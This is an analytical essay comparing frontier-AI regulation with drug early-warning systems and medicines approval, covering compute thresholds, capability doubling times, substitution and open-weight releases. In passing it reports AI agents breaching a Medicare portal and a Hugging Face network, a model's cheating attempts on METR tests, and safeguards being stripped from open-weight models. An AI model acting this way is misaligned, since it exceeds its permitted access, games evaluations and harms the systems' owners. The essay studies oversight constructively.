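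- Release. The developer opens the model in stages, so that defenders get it first. Mondaq notes that EU guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests staged access and vetted users.

AI has no equivalent of the prescription, though. A doctor examines the patient before prescribing and can refuse. A model's safeguards can use only the request and any available information about the account, and a defender and an attacker may type the same words. Developers deal with this by refusing some harmless requests as well. Anthropic admits that its new classifier for Fable 5 interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

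Conditions on access avoid that problem but raise the question of who chooses the users. When OpenAI prepared to launch GPT-5.6, the government asked it to begin with a small group of approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers". The DEA also chooses users, in a sense, but it applies statutory criteria that applicants can read. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) concluded that the June episode showed the lack of a consistent framework for AI.

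Mayer Brown suggests a modest improvement within existing law. Once officials know which technical features worry them, the Commerce Department could publish a control in its export category for technologies it has not yet classified. Developers would then know in advance what level of ability requires a licence. This would be a full listing because it would name a capability and apply to everyone who reached it, whereas the June letter named two products of one company. Officials would still have to define the capability, and the trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon suggests that this would be difficult.

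Some capabilities may be too dangerous to allow even with conditions. If a model gave amateurs a reliable way to produce a pandemic virus and all its safeguards could be bypassed, a recall would be the right response, and the AI Act provides for one. Requiring approval before release would be stricter still. But if a recall were the only legal tool, officials would face the same choice as the DEA did with 2-FDCK, between the harshest measure and a slow procedure, and they would be tempted to use the harshest measure on weak evidence.

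### Computing power as a precursor

Drug agencies also control chemicals used to make drugs. US law has two lists of them. One includes ephedrine, which people use to make methamphetamine, and the other includes common solvents such as acetone. Most buyers of acetone are not making drugs, so the rules for these chemicals are lighter than those for the drugs themselves. Sellers must record certain transactions, report them to regulators and limit how much one customer can buy.

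The computing power used to train a model plays a similar role in AI. It is harmless by itself, developers need a lot of it to build the most capable models, and officials can measure it before anyone knows what the model will do. The AI Act's notification rule is based on this measure and applies as soon as a developer knows that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training ends.

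Drug law controls precursors such as ephedrine to keep them away from people who would misuse them. The AI Act, however, does not limit how much computing power anyone can buy. It treats the amount used to train a model as evidence about the model, which works only if that amount reliably indicates risk.

Chemistry fixes the most methamphetamine that a kilogram of ephedrine can yield, and that figure will be the same in twenty years. The number of operations used to train an AI model has no such fixed relation to its capability. Better training methods produce more capability from the same number of operations, and a small model can learn a good deal from a large one's answers. A model under the threshold in 2027 may therefore do what only models far above it could do in 2024. Proxies usually become less reliable in this way, because the rule still measures the same quantity after its relation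 to the hazard has changed.

Much of the change in a model's capabilities happens after training, so a threshold based on training computation doesn't measure it. Mythos Preview scored higher in AISI's attack tests when given more tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on puzzles after a change of settings. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one training run, so any rule based on training computation must rate them as equally dangerous, yet Anthropic released one to the public and the other only to selected defenders.

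The proxy can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass 10^25 operations with models that are unremarkable for their time. The AI Office would then spend its time reading their notifications and arguments for exemption. This resembles the over-reporting that the designers of coordinated disclosure feared, though these reports would be easy to sort.

The Commission can use delegated acts to correct part of the drift, by raising the threshold when too many ordinary models cross it. Designation is a better way to catch small but dangerous models than lowering the threshold, which would also bring in every harmless model of the same size. The best justification for the presumption is that it requires a developer whose model crosses the threshold to test and protect that model, which is reasonable to ask of anyone who has spent that much on training. The threshold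 would be a poor basis for a ban, or for an order like the one of 12 June, because crossing it does not show that a model does anything dangerous.

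## Speed, substitution and spread

Legal control is most useful when the hazard has changed little between its assessment and the law taking effect. This is usually true of drugs, because a compound stays the same during the review. By the time a law on AI takes effect, the best models may have improved several times over, and companies that nobody assessed may offer the same ability.

### Where the time goes

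The time between a new hazard's appearance and its legal control has three parts. The detection delay runs from when the drug or capability first exists until somebody recognises it. The assessment delay runs from then until experts have judged the risk. The control delay runs from their judgement until a legal rule takes effect.

The stimulant 2-methylmethcathinone (2-MMC) recently went through all three delays. Its detection delay is unknown because nobody recorded when a chemist first made it for sale. It had been available in the EU since at least 2013, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/2062* (2025). The EUDA's Scientific Committee assessed it in May 2025, and countries had until 12 July 2026 to change their laws. The assessment delay was about twelve years and the control delay was under fourteen months.

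There was little to assess for most of the twelve years, so the wait was less negligent than it sounds. Countries reported 2,196 cases up to 2024, 1,902 of them in the last three years. According to the EMCDDA guidelines, the EU's deadlines start only after a signal of a possible threat at EU level, so they cover only the end of the process. Detection adds to the delay, because working out the structure of an unknown drug can take many weeks, and thousands of people may have used it by then, according to Chemistry World's *Minority Report-esque AI predicts new designer drugs before they’re made*.

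With AI, the delays can occur at different stages. A developer that tests its model during training may have almost no detection delay, while OpenAI took weeks to find its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. The control delay can also be close to zero. The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect at once, but the government never published an assessment.

### The EU timetable applied to AI

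If a measure doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every four months, which is close to what AISI and Anthropic estimated for METR's time horizons in May and June 2026. For a new drug, the EU allows five weeks for an initial report, two for the Commission to request a risk assessment and six to complete the assessment. The AI measure would grow about 1.7 times in those thirteen weeks. Allowing six more months for changes to national law brings the total to nine months, in which the measure would grow about 4.8 times. If the best model could manage ten-hour tasks when officials began their report, the best model nine months later could manage tasks of about 48 hours.

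The nine months exclude the time the Commission takes to adopt the measure and the two to four months in which the Parliament and the Council can object. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2004/757/JHA* (2004) sets no number of days for the adoption.

The early steps for 2-MMC were completed on schedule. The agency submitted its initial report on 4 April 2025. The Commission requested an assessment eleven days later and received it six weeks after that, on 27 May. It adopted the directive twenty weeks later, on 14 October. The directive entered into force on 12 January 2026, according to EUDA's *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs* (2026), and member states then had six months to put it into national law. The process took a little over 15 months from the initial report to the last deadline.

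| Period | Growth if the measure doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks, up to the end of the risk assessment | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 9 months, with six months for national law | 8.0 times | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 15¼ months, as for 2-MMC | 34 times | 14 times | 4.5 times |

These figures depend on the doubling time, and METR's recent measurements are a weak basis for estimating it. METR's tasks no longer measure the longest horizons reliably, and its result for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 times higher when it excluded cheating attempts than when it counted them as failures. That scoring choice changed the model's result by more than nine months of growth would in this example.

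A longer time horizon also doesn't translate directly into danger. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview completed only six more steps on average than Claude Opus 4.6, but it sometimes took over the whole network, which Opus 4.6 never did.

The best available model improves at this rate, but a model under assessment changes much less unless somebody gives it better tools. Slow procedures therefore do the most harm when the law lists models one at a time, because newer models have overtaken each one by the time it is listed. If the law lists a capability threshold instead, it covers any new model that reaches the threshold as soon as that model appears, and the fifteen-month wait happens only once.

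European countries can also shorten the control delay themselves. When the EU listed 2-MMC, 21 member states already controlled it in some form. According to EUDA, a Latvian health agency has been able since 2013 to ban the distribution of a new substance for up to a year once someone reports it to the EU system. An AI law could similarly allow a short, renewable restriction while a testing institute finishes its work.

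Drug harms can grow quickly too. US poison centres received 304 reports about cathinone derivatives (stimulants such as 2-MMC, sold there as "bath salts") in 2010 and 6,138 in 2011, according to figures that Stackhouse collected. If growth was steady, reports doubled in less than three months, though publicity may have prompted more calls. The centres received only a little over 1,000 reports in the first quarter of 2012, which suggests that the growth had stopped. Harms from a drug can fall when people lose interest in it, but AI developers rarely lose the ability to build a model as good as their last one.

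### One stimulant after another

Substitution occurs when producers respond to a ban by switching to a similar substance that is still legal. The EU decided to control the stimulant mephedrone, or 4-MMC, in December 2010. A close relative, 3-MMC, has been on the European market since at least 2012. It has the same atoms as mephedrone, but one small group is attached at a different position on the molecule's ring. EUDA (2026) concludes that 3-MMC apparently entered the market as an uncontrolled alternative to mephedrone.

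The EU listed 3-MMC more than nine years later. By then, five countries had reported 27 deaths with confirmed exposure to it, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2022/1326* (2022). Countries had until February 2023 to change their laws. Seizures of 2-MMC, which has the same group at yet another position, rose sharply from 2022, the year the EU listed 3-MMC.

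The evidence that the last step followed the same pattern is weaker. EUDA links the return of several of these stimulants to a new supply route from India, which replaced companies in China after China controlled the drugs. 3-MMC came back in large quantities before the EU banned it. The listing may have encouraged sellers to switch to 2-MMC, but cheap new supplies could have produced much of the increase anyway.

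Laboratories had known about 2-MMC for years when sellers turned to it, and a chemist could easily have guessed that it might replace 3-MMC. However, countries had reported only 294 cases before 2022, which is little evidence for a listing that requires severe harm. Regulators who wait for such evidence will usually list a substance only after sellers have switched to the next one.

### What replaces a restricted model?

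A rival developer's model is the most obvious replacement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview's first result in AISI's simulated attack, so an order against Anthropic alone would have left that ability on sale elsewhere. This differs from what happened with mephedrone, because OpenAI would presumably have built GPT-5.5 whatever the government did to Anthropic. But a rival model creates the same difficulty for officials who list products by name, and a threshold that applies to every developer largely solves it.

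A closer equivalent to a designer drug would be a model that its developer deliberately kept just under the EU's computing threshold. As with 3-MMC, the producer would be responding to the exact wording of the law. The motive would be hard to prove, because companies also have commercial reasons to prefer smaller models, such as lower running costs. The Commission can designate such a model anyway, so the loophole is narrower than the one in drug law.

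The most serious replacement is an open-weight model that catches up with a restricted closed one. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind. In July AISI put the gap for cyber tasks at four to seven months. If the gap is four months, a thirteen-week assessment would finish about a month before open-weight models caught up. A nine-month process would end two to five months after they had caught up, and one as long as 2-MMC's would end eight to eleven months after.

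Both estimates describe a typical gap, which could be longer or shorter for a particular ability. An open-weight model may match a closed one on familiar tests but do worse on unfamiliar work. The estimates may also understate how far ahead the leading companies are, because a developer can have a capability for months before it releases a model. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. If officials learned of a capability before release, they would have more time than the published lag suggests.

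### Releases that cannot be undone

When police seize a shipment of 2-MMC, nobody can take those doses. Sellers need chemicals, a laboratory and transport to replace them, and police can interrupt any of these. Reported cases between 2022 and 2024 amounted to 45.7 tonnes, so sellers have to keep moving a lot of powder. A ban can therefore still reduce supply years after the drug first appeared.

Potent drugs are harder to intercept. A few grams in an envelope can make many thousands of doses, according to the EMCDDA. A model's parameters are much harder to contain than drugs, because copying them costs almost nothing and using them doesn't use them up. A court can order a website to delete its copy of a model, but once thousands of people have downloaded it, nobody can find all the other copies.

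A new AI capability is more like a published drug recipe than a powder. The American chemist Alexander Shulgin described how to make many psychedelic drugs in two self-published books. Stackhouse recounts how sellers of "research chemicals" skimmed them for compounds that were easy to make and then sold these online. Governments could ban the compounds, but the instructions stayed in circulation. EUDA, by contrast, leaves technical details that could help illicit producers out of the public version of its report on a chemical used to make 3-MMC. Only verified police and regulatory authorities can request the full text.

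Regulating an open-weight model after its release still has some effect. The largest models need expensive hardware, and the law can stop companies from offering them as a service. Removing a model from the main download sites also makes it harder for casual users to find. But a determined attacker with a copy and enough computing power can still use it.

Testers therefore have to assess an open-weight model before release, and with its safeguards removed, since users can remove them. A thirteen-week test would delay every such model, including the great majority that are harmless. It would also delay outside researchers, who value these models because they can study them without a company's permission. It would make more sense to require the wait only for models whose early test results are close to a threshold.

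### A few months to prepare

One reply is that a warning can be useful even if control fails. When a capability first appears in a closed model, the developer can withhold it from attackers and give it to defenders, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. If open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up on cyber tasks, defenders have about that long to find and fix the flaws the model can exploit.

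This argument works well for cyberattacks on maintained software. It is weaker for old hospital or factory equipment that rarely gets updates, and for biological threats, where a vaccine can take longer than the whole lag. In the coordinated disclosure proposal's cyber scenario, the head start lasted a year, two or three times as long as the lag now appears to be. The head start also shrinks if attackers steal the model or get around its safeguards.

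The head start is more useful if defenders get the warning before the assessment is finished. If they had to wait for a thirteen-week assessment, a four-month lag would leave them about a month. The European drug network sends out a new compound's chemical data as soon as the agency confirms that the compound qualifies, so laboratories could look for 2-MMC years before anybody assessed its risk. An AI office could tell defenders within days which ability a developer had found and under what test conditions, and send its judgement of the danger later. Some of these early warnings would be mistaken, but a defender who checks a system unnecessarily loses much less than a company does when a government bans its product.

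### Warning before detection

Some chemists try to predict new drugs before they appear. Michael Skinnider and other researchers developed DarkNPS, software that uses a recurrent neural network, a type of AI model that learns patterns in sequences. They trained it on the structures of known designer drugs, written as text, and had it generate millions of similar ones. They treat the structures it generates most often as the ones illicit chemists are most likely to make.

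A laboratory with an unknown powder measures the mass of its molecules and of the fragments they break into. DarkNPS picks out the generated structures with the right mass, then ranks them by how likely they are and how well they would explain the fragments. According to the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that introduced DarkNPS, the top-ranked structure was exactly right 51% of the time, and the correct structure was in the top ten 86% of the time. Chemistry World reports that the process takes a few days. The US Drug Enforcement Administration, the UN drugs office, the EU's drug agency and Germany's federal police were using the software, according to the University of British Columbia, which publicised the work.

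DarkNPS mainly shortens the detection delay. It doesn't predict how many people a drug will kill, and it works best on variations of known chemical families. Closely related drugs are also hard to tell apart. Mephedrone, 3-MMC and 2-MMC have the same mass, so the software has to rely on their fragments and on its estimate of which drug is most likely.

Predictions could also shape the law. Stackhouse suggested using computer-aided drug design to write bans that cover compounds before anyone sells them. These bans would be precise enough to tell people what is illegal and would include exceptions for research. The exceptions would be important because most of the millions of structures that DarkNPS generates will never become street drugs, and some related compounds could be useful medicines.

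AI has no comparable catalogue of possible abilities. Forecasters mostly extend trends in scores, which gives a rough date for a level of performance but doesn't identify which model will reach it or what people will do with that model. The trend can also change. In 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, which implies growth of 3.3 times in a year, while the later estimate of four months implies eight times.

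Even a rough forecast can help testers prepare. A testing institute could build a simulated network that no current model can break into, so that the test is ready when a capable enough model arrives. DarkNPS's list of structures similarly lets a laboratory recognise a drug that nobody has yet reported. If the network takes six months to build and capability doubles every four months, capability grows about 2.8 times during that time, so a new test has to be far too hard for the best current model when work on it begins.

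## Medicines regulation as a rival model

Drug agencies have to look for new compounds from outside because the producers hide, but the companies that train frontier models are mostly well known. Regulators could therefore treat these models like licensed medicines instead, whose makers must show that a product is safe before they sell it and report the harm it does afterwards.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, wants an approval system of this kind, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. On a podcast in October 2026, Hinton said that a drug company must do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells anything. He thought AI companies should face at least the same requirement, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (IT之家, 2026).

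### From first trial to withdrawal

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this system approval regulation. A regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage. A new medicine goes through these steps:

1. The company tests the molecule on animals.
2. It obtains "investigational new drug" status from the FDA, which it needs before it can study the drug in people.
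3. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity in people who do not have the disease. Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in patients.
4. The company submits a very large dossier of trial and manufacturing data, and the regulator decides whether it may sell the drug.
5. After approval, the regulator inspects factories, often requires further trials and collects reports of adverse events, which are harms associated with the product.
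6. If the drug turns out to be riskier than it seemed, the regulator can change the label or take the drug off the market.

The regulator's power to refuse approval gives drug companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would. Companies also want the regulator's good opinion for their next product, because new drugs earn more than old ones. AI developers release new models every few months, so they would probably feel this pressure even more.

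Monitoring after sale is necessary because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. A reaction that affects one patient in 50,000 will probably not occur in a trial of 3,000. US rules give a manufacturer 15 days to report a reaction that is serious and not already on the label, and doctors and patients can send in reports too. Analysts then look for reactions that people report unusually often with one product. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

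PRR = (*a* / *n*) ÷ (*c* / *m*)

Here *n* is the number of reports about the drug and *a* is how many of them mention the reaction, while *m* and *c* are the same figures for all other drugs. Suppose 25 of 500 reports about a new painkiller mention liver failure, compared with 1,000 of 100,000 reports about all other drugs. The shares are 5% and 1%, so the ratio is 5.

The ratio can be calculated without knowing how many people take the drug. But the result is only a signal. News coverage of liver failure could raise the ratio, as could doctors prescribing the drug to patients who were already ill, so somebody has to read the individual cases. An AI office could calculate the same ratio for chatbots, for instance to see whether one model accounts for an unusual share of complaints about self-harm. It would need reports that name the model, but reports in incident databases often don't.

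### Can a regulator approve a frontier model?

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for medicines because the product is easy to define, the companies are known, tests exist for the likely harms and outsiders can see that a trial is happening. Most frontier developers are known companies, but AI meets the other conditions less well.

A drug trial measures an endpoint, an outcome such as death or liver damage that the researchers choose in advance. Toxicologists know how to measure liver damage and what it leads to. Nobody can yet predict how much real damage a model with a given score on a hacking test will cause. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026 by a former White House staff member, describes the practical result. It argues that by restricting Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 the US government had in effect begun to license models, although nobody, including the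 officials, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. It also argues that the government would refuse every request until somebody wrote a standard.

Supporters of approval can reply that drug regulators often accept surrogate endpoints, such as tumour growth, in place of the outcome people care about most, such as death. Completing AISI's simulated attack could similarly stand in for the ability to attack a real company. But cancer researchers can check years later whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, and they still argue about how far to trust such measures. AI testers have very little follow-up of this kind.

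*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that officials publish the thresholds that trigger a review but keep their test methods secret, as they did when export rules specified the length of encryption keys. Developers would then know when they needed a review, but not how to pass it.

Regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions, and a doctor usually decides who gets it. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses, and its customers can add tools or train it further. Testers may also fail to imagine the harm that matters. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of financial stress tests that, before the 2008 crisis, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

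But approval could be limited to specific risks. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test for cyber, biological and "deception" or agentic risks, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Monitoring after release would have to catch everything else, which is reasonable for harms that begin with a few cases but not for a catastrophe.

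A failed drug is usually shelved and harms nobody, but an AI model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, as the Hugging Face break-in demonstrated. A thief can also copy the model. A regulator who first sees it a month before release may therefore be too late to prevent harm.

Under medicines law, a company needs investigational status before it gives a drug to its first volunteer. An AI developer could likewise need permission before it lets a new model act as an agent with access to the internet or the company's own systems. Carpenter and Ezell also consider requiring approval for large training runs, some later changes to a model and the operation of large data centres. A regulator has less evidence to go on when it must decide earlier.

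Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, contrasts AI companies, which test their products behind closed doors, with the drug industry, where the FDA sets the framework for trials. The contrast is fair. Drug companies also test their own products, but not in private, because the regulator knows that the molecule is under study, clinics take part, and outside scientists and statisticians help design and analyse the trial. Even so, Carpenter and Ezell note that many important trials go unreported. An AI developer can run a test twenty times in an afternoon and submit the result it likes best. An approval system would therefore need developers to register their tests in advance, or public institutes to repeat them.

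If approval cost close to a billion dollars, only the largest developers could afford it. In medicine, though, most of the expense comes from the trials rather than the regulator's decision, and large AI developers already run many of the relevant tests. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. This would protect them but miss a small company that trained a dangerous model on a larger model's answers. The government would also have to pay for expertise. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while the country's AI testing institute is still a small office.

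A company can withdraw a closed model faster than a drug, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Monitoring after approval is also a weak point in medicine, because a company has much less reason to finish studies quickly once its product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

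Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for an approval system for frontier models may not exist yet, but they do not rule one out. American medicines law did not require approval at first. A 1906 act let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, approval before sale came in the 1930s, and Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI law could develop in the same way from the reporting duties that California, New York and the EU have already created. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under this plan, the worst harms might happen before regulators had learned enough to prevent them.

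### Approval and the US Constitution

American courts might treat a licence to release a model as a restriction on speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model. They doubt it protects the model's parameters, which are instructions to a machine. The First Amendment probably also protects text that people produce with a model's help.

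An approval law could then count as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. Courts allow some licensing of this kind if the standards are clear, officials decide promptly, a judge can review the decision and the government must justify any refusal. A rule that does not depend on the content of speech does not need all these safeguards, but Mark and Scher expect some safety tests to depend on content, such as those for instructions on making biological weapons.

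The comparison with medicines is much weaker if the government has to justify a refusal. The FDA can turn down a drug because the company has not proved its case. An AI regulator might have to show that the model is dangerous, which is closer to what the EU does before it lists a substance as an illicit drug. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or a model's output is speech, so the government may never face this burden. Mark and Scher think that a careful approval law would probably survive a free speech challenge. They point out that courts have often upheld rules on what software does, and that in 2010 the Supreme Court accepted limits on teaching designated terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent.

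They are more worried about speed. Congress would first have to pass a law, because courts now want clear authority for any rule of major economic or political importance. The White House could then take up to 90 days to review a draft rule, the public would normally have 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review could take another 90 days. Together, these steps could take 210 to 240 days, not counting the drafting.

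A separate law requires an agency to get approval before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. Mark and Scher say approval can take 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268, and a change in the safety tests could restart the process. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these procedures. Without an exemption, a capability that doubled every four months would roughly quadruple while the agency was finishing its first rule.

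### How the comparison shapes the remedy

People who compare AI with medicines tend to propose trials and licences. Other comparisons lead to different proposals, as Vermeer (2024) shows in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND. He examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not medicines.

Vermeer found that governance worked best when the people involved agreed on what they were trying to prevent, when there was something physical to control, and when government and industry cooperated. Nuclear controls benefited from the first two conditions but not the third. Governments could monitor fissile material and weapons tests. He therefore thinks an international agency could suit AI if it turns out to be very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that officials can track. If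 the risks are small, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet.

Vermeer prefers the example of genetic engineering for AI that is dangerous but cheap to build. In the 1970s, scientists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then agreed on restrictions at a conference in Asilomar, California. He uses encryption as a warning, because the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but determined users got it anyway. American companies lost sales, and the weak versions made for export left security flaws that engineers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer advises governments to be wary of any policy that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model parameters. Withdrawing an open-weight model would be such a policy, whereas a medicines regulator can have pills removed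 from pharmacies.

The proposals of 2026 fit this pattern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI models with aeroplanes and asked for a federal power to block or reverse releases (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Hassabis used Finra, the industry-funded body that polices Wall Street, as his example and proposed a tester funded by AI companies, with reviews voluntary at first. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) starts from nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, and recommends hazard levels and independent examiners inside the companies.

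All three concern much the same companies and dangers, so the choice of comparison seems to explain much of the difference in what they recommend. A preference for a particular kind of regulator may also influence the choice of comparison, since somebody who already wants an industry-funded body has a good reason to think of Finra.

### Five questions for the two models

| Question | Drug early warning | Medicines regulation |
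|---|---|---|
| Who must detect the harm? | Police, customs, hospitals and laboratories, which report through their governments | The maker, through trials and later reports; doctors and patients add their own |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | The authorities, who need evidence of severe risk before they ban a drug | The maker, who needs evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling |
| What triggers action? | The discovery of an unknown compound, then signals of harm | The maker's application, then reports of adverse events |
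| What happens to unknown producers? | The system works without knowing who they are | They never apply, so the police have to deal with them |
| What happens under uncertainty? | The drug normally stays off the list while monitoring continues | The medicine stays off the market |

No single rule is right for every AI model whose safety is uncertain. Keeping them all off the market would hold back many harmless ones, and leaving them all on sale would sometimes mean acting only after people had been harmed.

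### A closed model and an altered one

Suppose a large company trains a closed model, and early tests suggest that it can break into well-defended networks. An early warning system like the one for new drugs would have no sample to analyse until the company released the model or its agents attacked somebody. Under a medicines system, the company would need permission before running the model internally with tools, again before offering it to selected testers, and again before selling it. Each stage would produce evidence for the next. The company would have to report incidents, and the regulator could order it to switch the model off.

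The medicines system is better here, as long as someone outside the company checks the tests. Outside detectors would still be useful as a backup, as they were in the Hugging Face break-in.

An anonymous group could download an open-weight model, train it further on hacking, remove its safeguards and post the result under an invented name. Nobody would apply for approval, submit test results or report incidents, and the regulator would have nobody to send a withdrawal order to. An approval law would make the release illegal, but officials would still have to find it.

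The law could require the developer of the original model to test, before publication, how dangerous an altered version could become. This would prevent some cases, but only where the law applies. TechCentral notes that Hassabis wants his standards to cover open models from every country but does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to take part.

The drug system fits this second case much better. A testing institute can download the file and measure what the model does without needing anyone's permission or the group's name, much as a forensic laboratory analyses a seized powder. It can send its results and the model's digital fingerprint to other institutes and to the sites that host models. It can also warn defenders privately first, as people who find software flaws do.

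Finding the file is harder than finding a drug, however. Customs officers may discover a new compound in a parcel, or a patient may fall ill from it, but a dangerous model may look like any other upload until somebody tests it. The group can also change the file's fingerprint with a trivial edit, so institutes would have to compare models' behaviour as well as their fingerprints. The drug system is a good guide to detecting such a model and warning about it, but a poor guide to controlling it, because a ban cannot retrieve the copies.

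A regulator would often face the two cases one after the other, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. An ability that a company submits for approval in January may be available to an anonymous group by summer.
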